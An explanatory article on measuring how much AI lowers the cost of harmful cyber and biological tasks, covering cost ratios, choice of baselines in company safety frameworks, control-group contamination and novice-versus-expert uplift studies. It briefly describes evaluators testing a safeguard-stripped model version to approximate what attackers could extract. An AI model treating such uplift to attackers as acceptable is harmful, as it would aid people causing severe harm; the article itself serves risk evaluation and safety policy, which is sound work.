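# Measuring how much AI lowers the cost of harmful tasks: choosing and checking the human baseline

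## What a claim of reduced cost says

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or producing a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs, and government institutes and specialist firms also run them. For cybersecurity, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of test: knowledge quizzes, hacking puzzles in isolated environments, exercises on simulated networks, forecasts of how far a model would cut an attacker's costs, and uplift studies.

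Uplift is how much an AI improves what a person can do, compared with not having it. A model that explains a procedure flawlessly provides no uplift if the person would have found an equally good explanation in a textbook just as fast. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes uplift studies as controlled trials comparing a group that has the model with a group that does not. The baseline is the performance, time or cost that evaluators compare the AI-assisted result with. In such a trial, it is the result of the group without the model.

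The word "uplift" has no settled use, however. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reserves it for harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and another. OpenAI's usage makes another model the baseline, so the resulting figure doesn't measure how well people perform without any model.

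### Why the cost of a harmful task matters

Some people who would like to do harm do not try, because it would take more money, time or skill than they have. If the cost falls, more of them can try, and those already trying can do so more often. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that lower costs would let more people carry out attacks, increase the rate of attacks and widen the range of targets. One of its examples is the fraudulent email written for a single recipient. Such emails take skilled labour, so attackers have to choose valuable targets, and automation would remove much of the reason to be selective.

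*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) considers all the small groups that have a motive for some attack and ranks them by net benefit, which is what the attack is worth to each group minus what it would cost. Groups with a negative net benefit hold back. When the cost falls, every group's net benefit rises and some become positive, even though nobody's motives have changed. The paper also acknowledges that cheaper AI could help defenders, so attacks might become more common while the total harm fell.

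Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the two effects "capability uplift", which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) forecasts that organisations with outdated defences will face both, as more actors launch more attacks for less money.

A lower cost is only one part of a risk estimate. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points out that a capability test identifies a hazard, while the risk also depends on how often people use the capability and what happens when they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models these parts explicitly. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, it calculates an expected yearly loss from the number of actors, the attempts each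 actor makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

The number of attempts per actor was not the largest source of change in any of the nine models, although one would expect cheaper attempts to increase it. The reasons given were that more attempts raise the risk of detection by the police and need infrastructure that attackers lack. This evidence is weak because language models playing the part of experts supplied most of the estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, ordinary work gives some reason to think that people who save time on a task do not automatically do more of it. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the time people said they saved with AI had almost no correlation (0.008) with the change they reported in their output.

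### Score, success rate, time and money

Evaluators report uplift in at least four units: scores, success rates, time and money. A figure such as "four times" could refer to any of them, and a figure in one unit cannot be converted into another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates directly across studies for the related reason that the studies range from written tests to supervised laboratory work.

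In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to people with little or no experience in the field. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a score ratio, the average score with the AI divided by the average score without it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the score ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift because it has no units and is easy to interpret, with 1 meaning no effect.

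But a score ratio doesn't measure time or money. We can't tell from the ratio of 4.16 how long the internet-only group would have needed to match the other group's accuracy, or whether it ever would have. The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline score. However good the AI is, the ratio can't exceed 2 if people without it get half the marks, but it can reach 20 if they get a twentieth.

If the baseline is zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This seems a reasonable alarm, but a small study can easily produce a zero. If ten people try a task and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in four, at the usual 95% confidence. People who fail in an afternoon might also succeed in a month, or hire someone who can do the task, so the cost may fall only modestly even when the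 score ratio is infinite.

Success rates and completion times can differ on whether AI helped, even within one study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79. When all five of the study's tasks were pooled in a statistical model, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI. On one task, growing cells in culture, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier.

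Someone could cite that trial for "no better", "1.4 times better" or "six days faster". The intervals around both ratios run from below 1 to 2.62, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether AI helped. The six-day difference has stronger statistical support, but it concerns one task, and participants were working on several tasks in parallel. Later models are far more capable than those in the trial, but the lesson about measurement still applies.

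Success rates do not measure cost either. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives the example of a model that succeeds in 1% of runs at $1 a run. An actor who keeps trying will spend about $100 on average before succeeding, even though the success rate makes the model seem incapable. Irregular calls this the expected cost per success, and AISI explains it the same way, as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In two of Irregular's own tests, a model succeeded 1.7% of the time at $3.81 a run and 4.16% of the time at $40.18 a run. The expected costs were $224 and $965, so the task with the higher success rate was more than four times as expensive. The measure suits attackers who can retry freely. Irregular grants that the chance of success matters more than the price when one failure alerts the target.

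Time is perhaps the easiest of the four to misread, because it looks so much like cost. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's models on harmless professional work such as preparing documents and spreadsheets. Experts reported taking 404 minutes per task on average, while GPT-5 produced a result in about four and a half minutes, making it 90 times faster. But other experts preferred its result to the human one only 39% of the time, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes. If 39% of results are good enough, a professional who asks the model, reviews the result and repeats until one is good enough will need about 2.6 rounds, or some 290 minutes. That is only 1.39 times faster than doing the task without the model.

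The table gives Patwardhan and colleagues' figures for four models. It shows speed as a multiple of the unaided expert's speed, and cost as the number of times cheaper than the unaided expert.

| Model | Result preferred to the expert's | Speed, model alone | Speed, with review and retries | Cost, model alone | Cost, with review and retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.46x | 5,172x | 0.53x |
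| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.06x | 1,265x | 1.22x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.28x | 480x | 1.47x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.39x | 474x | 1.63x |

The model with the worst results has the highest raw speed, but a professional who relied on it would take more than twice as long as one who ignored it. Savings in time and money also differ, even though the money figure is mostly hours multiplied by wages. The corrected figures are rough. Patwardhan and colleagues think they understate how much the models help, since people learn to ask better and review faster. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake, which would reduce the savings.

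In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. The first checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second likes the draft and sends it after six minutes without correcting either error. Measured by time alone, the first analyst is 2.6 times faster than a person working by hand and the second is 15 times faster, but only the first has done the job. Lijo therefore argues that any figure for time saved should be read alongside the errors left in the work.

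The choice of tasks also matters. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times faster, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes the difference to people using AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as a polished dashboard that the project hardly needs. The estimates are self-reported and METR doubts their size, but the gap is what one would expect if AI led people to take on more low-value tasks.

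### The cost ratio

The cost ratio is the cost of a task without the AI divided by its cost with the AI, for the same quality and the same chance of success:

cost ratio = cost without the AI ÷ cost with the AI

The cost may be in hours or money, as long as both halves of the fraction use the same unit. The comparison holds quality equal, which rules out Lijo's six-minute brief. It also holds the chance of success equal, so the cost of a single run that usually fails can't be compared with the cost of a person who usually succeeds. Some AI companies write their safety thresholds as cost reductions, so both halves of the fraction matter for release decisions.

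Suppose a town council needs a report on how residents use its buses. Somebody says it takes 40 person-hours, the total hours worked by everyone involved. With an AI model, the council's staff produce an equally good report in 10 person-hours and are just as likely to finish. The cost ratio is 40 ÷ 10, or 4. Then a comparable team writes the report without the AI in only 20 person-hours. This lowers the ratio to 20 ÷ 10, or 2, and the saving from 30 person-hours to 10.

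Staff using the AI still need 10 hours, and an evaluator could have timed those hours to the minute and still got the ratio wrong by a factor of two. The error can also run the other way. If the team had needed 80 hours, the true ratio would have been 8. For a harmful task, a baseline that is too high overstates the model's danger, and one that is too low understates it.

An evaluator has to settle five things to fix the top of the fraction, and it makes sense to take them in this order:

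- The tools that people without the AI may use. Last year's bus report or a good search engine could account for many of the missing hours. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds leave open whether the human baseline already includes help from AI.
- The people. A transport analyst and a summer intern will not need the same time. In biosecurity, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, states may gain less than others in relative terms because their abilities are already high.
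- The quality bar, which is the standard a result must meet to count as done. A draft for discussion takes less work than a report the council can publish.
- The hours. Someone can watch a team and time it, or ask an experienced person how long the job would take, and such estimates can be badly off.
- The costs that count. Wages and bought data belong in the sum, and so, if the council rejected two earlier versions, do the hours that went into them.

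## Choosing what people may use without the AI

"Without the AI" can mean several things. The team that wrote the council's bus report in 20 person-hours might have had no generative AI, meaning no software that writes text or code on request. An evaluator could also allow the team a search engine, a model from two years ago or the best model now on sale. The cost ratio depends on both the new model and the comparison condition, which is the set of tools and information that the baseline group may use.

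The table gives invented hours for four versions of the baseline team. In every row, staff with the new model finish an equally good report in 10 person-hours.

| The baseline team may use | What the ratio measures | Baseline hours | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | Everything generative AI has added so far | 20 | 2.0 |
| Internet search as it now is | The gain for someone who would otherwise look things up online | 16 | 1.6 |
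| A model from 2024 | The gain since 2024 | 14 | 1.4 |
| The best public model | The gain from this one release | 11 | 1.1 |

All four ratios are correct, so a company could truthfully announce either that its model halves the cost of the report or that it saves one hour in eleven.

### What speaks for and against each condition

A baseline without generative AI lets evaluators measure the technology's whole contribution. It also stays roughly constant while models improve, so they can compare a figure from 2025 with one from 2027. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, describes human performance as a more static comparison point than the scores of recent models.

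The drawback of a no-AI baseline is that fewer and fewer people work without AI. Somebody who wants to do harm in 2026 can already use public models, so a ratio against no AI overstates what a company would prevent by withholding one more model. "No AI" can also mean different things, because people without AI may still have textbooks, colleagues, the web and specialist software, each of which can lower the ratio. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample wording for evaluators, the baseline group has the whole internet and basic scientific software but no AI assistants.

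Controlled trials usually let the group without the AI use internet search. Hong and colleagues did this for their laboratory novices, and Zhang and colleagues for their biology problems. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise describes uplift studies as comparisons with existing tools such as search engines. Participants already know how to search, and the result is easy to explain. A few years ago, search-only access also meant practically no generative AI. Search engines now show AI-generated answers, so an evaluator has to decide whether to leave them in.

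Comparing with an older model is cheaper because an evaluator can run both models on the same tasks without recruiting anyone. METR, for example, has compared two models on a fixed task. But a model's results depend heavily on the software around it. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which better prompting and tools raised a model's scores by as much as a significantly larger model would have. A 2024 model running in 2026 software therefore doesn't fairly represent what people could do in 2024. The comparison also doesn't show how much the older model helped relative to having no AI. A new model could be 1.4 times cheaper to work with than an old one whether the old one helped a great deal or hardly at all.

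The best public model is the natural baseline for a company deciding whether to release a new one, since the comparison shows what the release would change. But the result can be out of date within weeks, because another company may publish a better model. Safeguards also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. If an evaluator compares that version with a public model that does refuse, part of the difference comes from the public model's refusals. Also removing those refusals would make the comparison ignore any protection that the public model's safeguards provide. The better choice depends on how easily malicious users can get around those safeguards.

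### How Google DeepMind changed its baselines

AI companies have published frameworks that state how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework is a useful example because its baselines differed within one document and later changed.

One of the five misuse levels in version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) concerned high-impact cyberattacks. A model would reach it by giving enough help to produce "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more", which a footnote defined relative to 2024 AI technology and tooling. The attack must therefore cost at least 10 times as much without the model as with it, even though the attacker without the model already has 2024 AI.

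The other four levels used different comparisons. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google compared using the model with using no generative AI. For fully automating AI research, it compared costs with those of humans who have AI tools. For accelerating AI research, it referred to the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. For a second cyber level, which covered attacks on weakly defended organisations, it required a drastic fall in cost but did not specify a baseline.

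| Level | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Compared with no generative AI | Compared with no generative AI |
| High-impact cyberattacks | At least ten times cheaper than with 2024 AI tools | Compared with no generative AI, no cost factor |
| Attacks on weakly defended organisations | "Drastically" cheaper, no baseline stated | No separate level |
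| Accelerating AI research | For example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Substantially above historical rates |
| Automating AI research | At a cost competitive with humans who use AI tools | At roughly the cost of a team of Google's researchers |

Mixing baselines made some sense. A company thinking of automating its research would otherwise employ researchers who use AI tools, so the relevant cost is that of those researchers. But readers could not compare the levels on a common scale. "Significantly assist", measured against a baseline of no AI, might be a lower or higher threshold than a tenfold saving measured against a 2024 baseline.

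The choice of 2024 also made the cyber level harder to reach than the same factor measured from no AI. The two ratios are linked by simple arithmetic:

ratio against no AI = (cost with no AI ÷ cost with 2024 tools) × (cost with 2024 tools ÷ cost with the new model)

In the bus example, a tenfold reduction means finishing in 1.4 hours if measured from the 2024 figure of 14 hours, or in 2 hours if measured from the 20 hours without AI. A model that got the job done in 1.7 hours would meet only the second target. Any saving that AI tools had already produced by 2024 did not count towards Google's threshold.

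In September 2025, Google removed the factor in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The cyber level now requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale", and a footnote specifies a baseline without generative AI for all misuse levels. Version 3.1 (2026) keeps both and was still the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in late July 2026.

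The new baseline alone should make the cyber level easier to reach, since savings from before 2025 now count. Because Google dropped the factor of ten at the same time, an outsider can't tell whether the threshold as a whole went up or down. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. One baseline for all kinds of misuse is clearer, and expected harm is closer to what matters than cost. But the new threshold leaves far more to the company's judgement, because whether uplift is "sufficient" for severe harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. Under the old one, an evaluator could in principle measure a tenfold saving and show that Google had judged it wrongly.

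### What other companies compare with

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also uses more than one baseline. A model reaches the High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 2021, but that was before ChatGPT, and the baseline is close to having no generative AI. The High level for AI research uses the 2024 productivity of OpenAI's own researchers as its baseline.

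The High threshold for cybersecurity does not include a year. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to larger-scale operations, for example through automation. If "existing" means at the time of the test, the baseline moves as attackers adopt new tools. A model that would have reached the threshold in 2025 might then miss it in 2026 because other tools had already removed the bottleneck. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning outcomes that nobody could bring about at that scale, or for that cost, with tools from about 2021 and no frontier AI. That criterion suggests a fixed baseline for cybersecurity too, but OpenAI uses it to choose which areas to track and does not repeat it in the threshold.

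The Critical cyber level is defined by what a model can do by itself, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. Evaluators need no human baseline to decide whether a model can do something, but without one they can't tell how much the model lowers the cost of the task.

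This wording may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it.

The Frontier Model Forum reproduces its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but it did not state what the enhancement was relative to. Microsoft's High level referred to "meaningful uplift" and also did not specify a baseline. Meta, like OpenAI at its Critical level, mostly described outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company.

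Amazon's threshold does specify a comparison, since it requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If tools include AI models, as they presumably do, the baseline rises each time any company publishes a stronger model. The uplift from Amazon's next model then shrinks, even if that model is unchanged.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" uplift, so companies have to use their own judgement and outsiders have trouble comparing the results. It suggests that the industry agree on a meaning, but companies would also need to agree on the baseline. If everyone accepted that 1.5 times was significant, the model in the bus example would reach that threshold when compared with no AI or internet search, but not when compared with a 2024 model or the best public one. The forum's own report uses both past and present baselines.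 It describes the critical threshold as a reduction in the expertise, resources or time "traditionally required", but recommends testing whether models outperform "other available baseline resources".

### How AI reaches the control group

If the baseline group, also called the control group, may not use AI, someone has to make sure its members don't. Contamination happens when they get some of the help they were supposed to do without. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift studies in biology and chemistry, and list several ways this happens.

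Participants in the control group may get help from AI without breaking any rule. A search engine may show an AI-written answer above the links, and people now use AI to write many of the pages that a search finds. Participants may also break the rules. A patient in the control group of a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug, but a participant in an uplift study can open a commercial chatbot in the evening and return the next day with the answer. If members of the two groups know each other or work in the same room, those with the AI may pass on what they learned from it. McCaslin and colleagues consider this a particular danger when a company recruits its own employees.

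Contamination generally makes the AI look less useful than it is, which for a harmful task would understate the danger. Suppose a quarter of the council's baseline teams secretly use the new model and finish in 10 hours, while the rest take 20. The average is then 17.5 hours, and the measured cost ratio falls from 2 to 1.75.

Real attackers may be highly motivated, so McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving participants good hourly pay and bonuses for reaching milestones. If the control group doesn't try hard, the baseline will be too low and the AI will look more dangerous than it is. But bonuses also give people a reason to cheat. The suggested remedy is to lend participants devices with monitoring software, and to report both the precautions and any notable breaches. Monitoring a lent laptop doesn't stop someone from using a phone at home, so it will work better in a supervised afternoon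 than in a trial lasting weeks.

Training can distort the comparison too. Some studies teach the AI group how to use the model well, and that training may include facts about the subject of the test. The AI group then does better partly because of the training. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving both groups the same training.

Some evaluators try to deal with AI on the web by simulating an earlier internet. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's phrase "2023 level online resources" as an example of how a study may define its control condition. They warn that such a definition leaves the designers many choices and that the right baseline may be hard to simulate. By 2025, parts of the internet already looked quite different from how they did in 2023. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to block some search engines and websites, or find other workarounds.

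Blocking a familiar search engine removes its ordinary links along with its AI answers, so participants may do worse than people did in 2023. Banning all recent pages would remove AI-written text, but also new articles that people wrote without AI. The evaluator should keep those articles in the baseline to measure what AI adds today, but exclude them to reconstruct what was possible in 2023.

Readers therefore learn little from the year on a label alone. Google's "2024" included AI tools. Anthropic's "2023" was meant to exclude their influence, although ChatGPT was already in wide use by then. OpenAI's "2021" refers to tools in general. The task can also change even when the tools are held fixed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that security changes continuously as people find new flaws and fix old ones, so a security tester with a 2021 toolkit would probably get less far against today's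 systems than against those of 2021.

### The dispute over a moving baseline

The case for comparing a new model with current public models is that a release decision can only affect the risk that the release adds, which companies call its marginal risk. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already available, a malicious user can turn to that one, and strict safeguards on the new model will inconvenience legitimate users without preventing much harm. Google accepts this reasoning in its framework. When deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, and says the marginal risk is likely low if they are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

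McCaslin and colleagues warn of the opposite error, which they call "ratcheting". When evaluators compare each model only with other recent models, the comparison models become more capable too, which can hide that the absolute level has become worrying. Suppose each new release divides the cost of the bus report by 1.3. After nine releases, the report costs less than a tenth of what it originally did, but each comparison has shown only a 1.3-fold reduction. A company whose threshold was a tenfold reduction from its previous model would never have reached it.

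Small studies make this worse because they may not detect the individual steps. Nine studies the size of Hong and colleagues' trial could each find no clear difference even if the total change was very large.

Using a fixed older model as the baseline partly avoids the problem. A comparison with Google's 2024 baseline would have included every gain after 2024, however many releases it took, but not the gains before then. McCaslin and colleagues also see a legitimate use for comparisons between models. A developer whose model is well behind the best ones may not be able to afford a human trial, but it can show that its model falls below a threshold by comparing it with a stronger model. This seems right, provided that somebody has tested the stronger model against a fixed standard.

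Another objection to relying on marginal risk is more about responsibility than measurement. If two companies release equally capable models in the same month, each can say that its own model adds almost no risk because the other's is available. Both may be right, even though the two releases together account for the whole increase in danger. The argument also favours whichever company releases second, although its model may still add some risk because it gives a malicious user another set of safeguards to try.

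OpenAI takes marginal risk into account, but with conditions. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". It limits how far one company can lower its safeguards in response to another, although several companies could still, in turn, each settle for safeguards only slightly better than those of the least careful developer. Google considers other companies' models along with factors such as the scale of the release and the record of past misuse, and does not set the same conditions.

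The two comparisons can inform different decisions. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google uses the baseline without generative AI to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level, and considers other public models only afterwards, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This order has an advantage over a single moving baseline, because a large cumulative rise will at least trigger an assessment. But it does not guarantee stricter safeguards, since a company could find that its model is far above the dangerous level, observe that its competitors' models are too, and release it anyway. If the company published both ratios, such as the 2.0 and 1.1 in the bus example, outsiders could see how much of its case for release rested on what others had already done.

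## Choosing the people: novices, technical users and experts

A cost ratio also depends on who does the task with AI and who does it without. Evaluators of harmful tasks make three comparisons that readers often confuse: novices with AI against novices without it, novices with AI against experts without it, and experts with AI against experts without it.

Suppose either a summer intern or a transport analyst could write the council's bus report, and the report would be equally good whoever wrote it, with or without the AI. The intern earns $15 an hour and the analyst $50. The intern needs 60 hours without the AI and 25 with it, while the analyst needs 20 hours without it and 10 with it.

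| Comparison | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Ratio in hours | Ratio in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern against intern | 60 | 25 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Unaided analyst against intern with AI | 20 | 25 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Analyst against analyst | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Comparing interns who use the AI with interns who don't measures the uplift for an intern. But many novices never finish harmful tasks without the AI, so for them there is no cost without AI to use as the numerator of the fraction.

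Comparing the intern with the unaided analyst changes both the person and the tools, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it does help show whether AI could stand in for a specialist. In the example, the intern takes five hours longer but costs the council $625 less. Wages are a poor guide for a criminal group, because a specialist may refuse to help or may report the group to the police, and avoiding that risk could be worth far more than the difference in pay.

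When evaluators compare analysts who use AI with analysts who don't, only the AI differs, and analysts can usually finish the task with or without it. This comparison is therefore the most likely to give a true cost ratio, but it can't show how many more people could now attempt the task.

### Novices with AI against two baselines

In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had AI with both novices and experts who did not. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and researchers from two universities.

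Ten of the 57 novices, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each of them usually did one coding task in one condition.

| Task set | Group | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | Coding | 1 | 13 hours |
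| ABC-Bench | Coding | 3 | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Written | 20 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Written | 18 | 4 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Written | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Written | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Written | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Written | 28 | 1.5 hours |

Participants without AI could search the internet, using a results page without AI-written answers. Those with AI could use several leading models from early 2025, all now well behind the best. About 90% of the participants with AI did not report trouble with the models' safeguards, but this includes people who didn't mention safeguards at all.

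The study's reported 4.16-fold gain in accuracy is a ratio of odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to a 3.5-fold gain.

The assisted novices did better on seven of the eight task sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, where they scored 0.534 and the unaided group scored 0.582. Everyone on that task received the research paper that described the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the searching that AI would have helped with. If they are right, giving the baseline group one well-chosen document can eliminate the measured uplift.

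The assisted novices outscored the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (0.413 to 0.310) and the Virology Capabilities Test (0.277 to 0.222). The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (0.325 to 0.253).

Models working alone often beat the novices using them. The best model scored 0.492 on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the assisted novices' score, and 0.605 on LAB-Bench, where the novices scored 0.422. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices did better than any model alone. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the others were probably overruling correct answers. A more practised user might have done the same work faster or better, in which case results from these novices overstate the cost with AI.

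When assisted participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, so these results don't show that a novice can safely copy whatever the model produces. In a real project, the mistakes would cause problems later. The written results also come from just ten people, which is weak evidence for claims about novices in general, however many questions each person answered.

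### Where the expert scores came from

The claim that novices beat experts compares groups that did not take the same test under the same conditions. In the expert baselines that Zhang and colleagues used, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The questions differed too, this time in the experts' favour. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of the AI model Beam, the expert figure for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test comes from subsets of questions chosen to match each expert's field. That figure doesn't show how a biologist would do on the whole test.

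The difference in time matters a great deal for cost. Suppose everyone used the full time allowed on the virology test. Dividing hours by the share of correct answers gives a rough cost per correct answer:

- Unaided novices: 1.5 ÷ 0.051, or about 29 hours.
- Novices with AI: 1.5 ÷ 0.277, or about 5.4 hours.
- Unaided experts: 0.5 ÷ 0.222, or about 2.3 hours.

On these figures, AI cut the hours a novice needed per correct answer to less than a fifth, but an unaided expert still needed less than half as many hours as a novice with AI. The novices' true hours are probably lower, since they could stop early if they were making no progress. Still, a higher score doesn't establish that a group needed fewer hours per correct answer when one group had at least three times as long.

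Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, explain much more fully how they obtained an expert baseline. Their three tasks combine biology with programming. They recruited people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience, and checked their CVs. Everyone needed at least a year of laboratory experience in molecular biology and two years of Python. Between 9 and 13 experts produced a scored result on each task, and the experts worked 175 person-hours in total.

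Each expert had up to five hours per task and received $200 for finishing it. An expert who used all five hours therefore earned $40 an hour, less than the $50 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their coding novices, some of whom worked on the same set of tasks. The pay depended on "reasonable effort", not on getting the answer right. McCaslin and colleagues think proper incentives may change participants' performance dramatically.

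The experts' mean scores were low, at 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1, and every model tested scored higher than the median expert. Liu and colleagues suspect that these scores understate what the experts could do. Several submissions contained programming errors, and on two tasks a specialist would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand instead of writing code. Feedback after the first task might also have helped the experts divide their time better on the later ones.

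The experts' scores also varied widely. On one task, a model with a perfect score ranked only at the 92nd percentile, which means one of the twelve experts also had a perfect score. The average expert score is the right baseline for someone who must take whichever biologist they can find, but it is too low for a group that can choose carefully.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of an expert, and advise testing other kinds of experts. They also recommend letting people use their usual tools. This seems right for a cost claim, because the unaided cost should be the cost to a competent person working in the ordinary way.

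### Who counts as a novice

The word "novice" is no better defined. Zhang and colleagues apply it to both a film graduate and a Python programmer with a science background. One unaided participant mentioned drawing on past laboratory work. Of the 153 novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 134 had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most had spent at least a year at college. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sets both a minimum and a maximum for what its non-experts may know.

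The term "technical user" is useful for someone who has scientific or programming skills but isn't a specialist in the task at hand. It would describe Zhang and colleagues' 47 coders better than "novice". Technical users can read a manual, write a script and notice some kinds of error, so they need less help from the AI and can probably use it more effectively.

The virology scores show how much the choice of baseline group matters. The assisted novices scored 0.277, which is 5.4 times the unaided novices' score but only 1.25 times the experts'. A baseline group of biology undergraduates would presumably have given a ratio between the two.

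People's skill with AI varies separately from their skill in biology. Someone who helped to run Hong and colleagues' trial points out in a METR post (2026) that a trial's result depends on both what the model can do and what its users manage to get out of it. About 40% of participants in the Hong trial never uploaded an image to a model, although pictures could have helped with troubleshooting. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, and uneven skill with AI was one of the recurring problems.

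*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore advises researchers to measure both kinds of skill before assigning anyone to a group, and then to randomise separately within each skill level. This prevents most of the skilled people from ending up in one group by chance. The study may still be too small to show whether novices gain more than technical users, because detecting that difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting the overall effect.

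Even a perfectly balanced group of volunteers may behave differently from real offenders, who might work for months rather than stop when a session ends. Zhang and colleagues let participants stop if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check, and most of those answering written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for success. These terms gave them little reason to persist.

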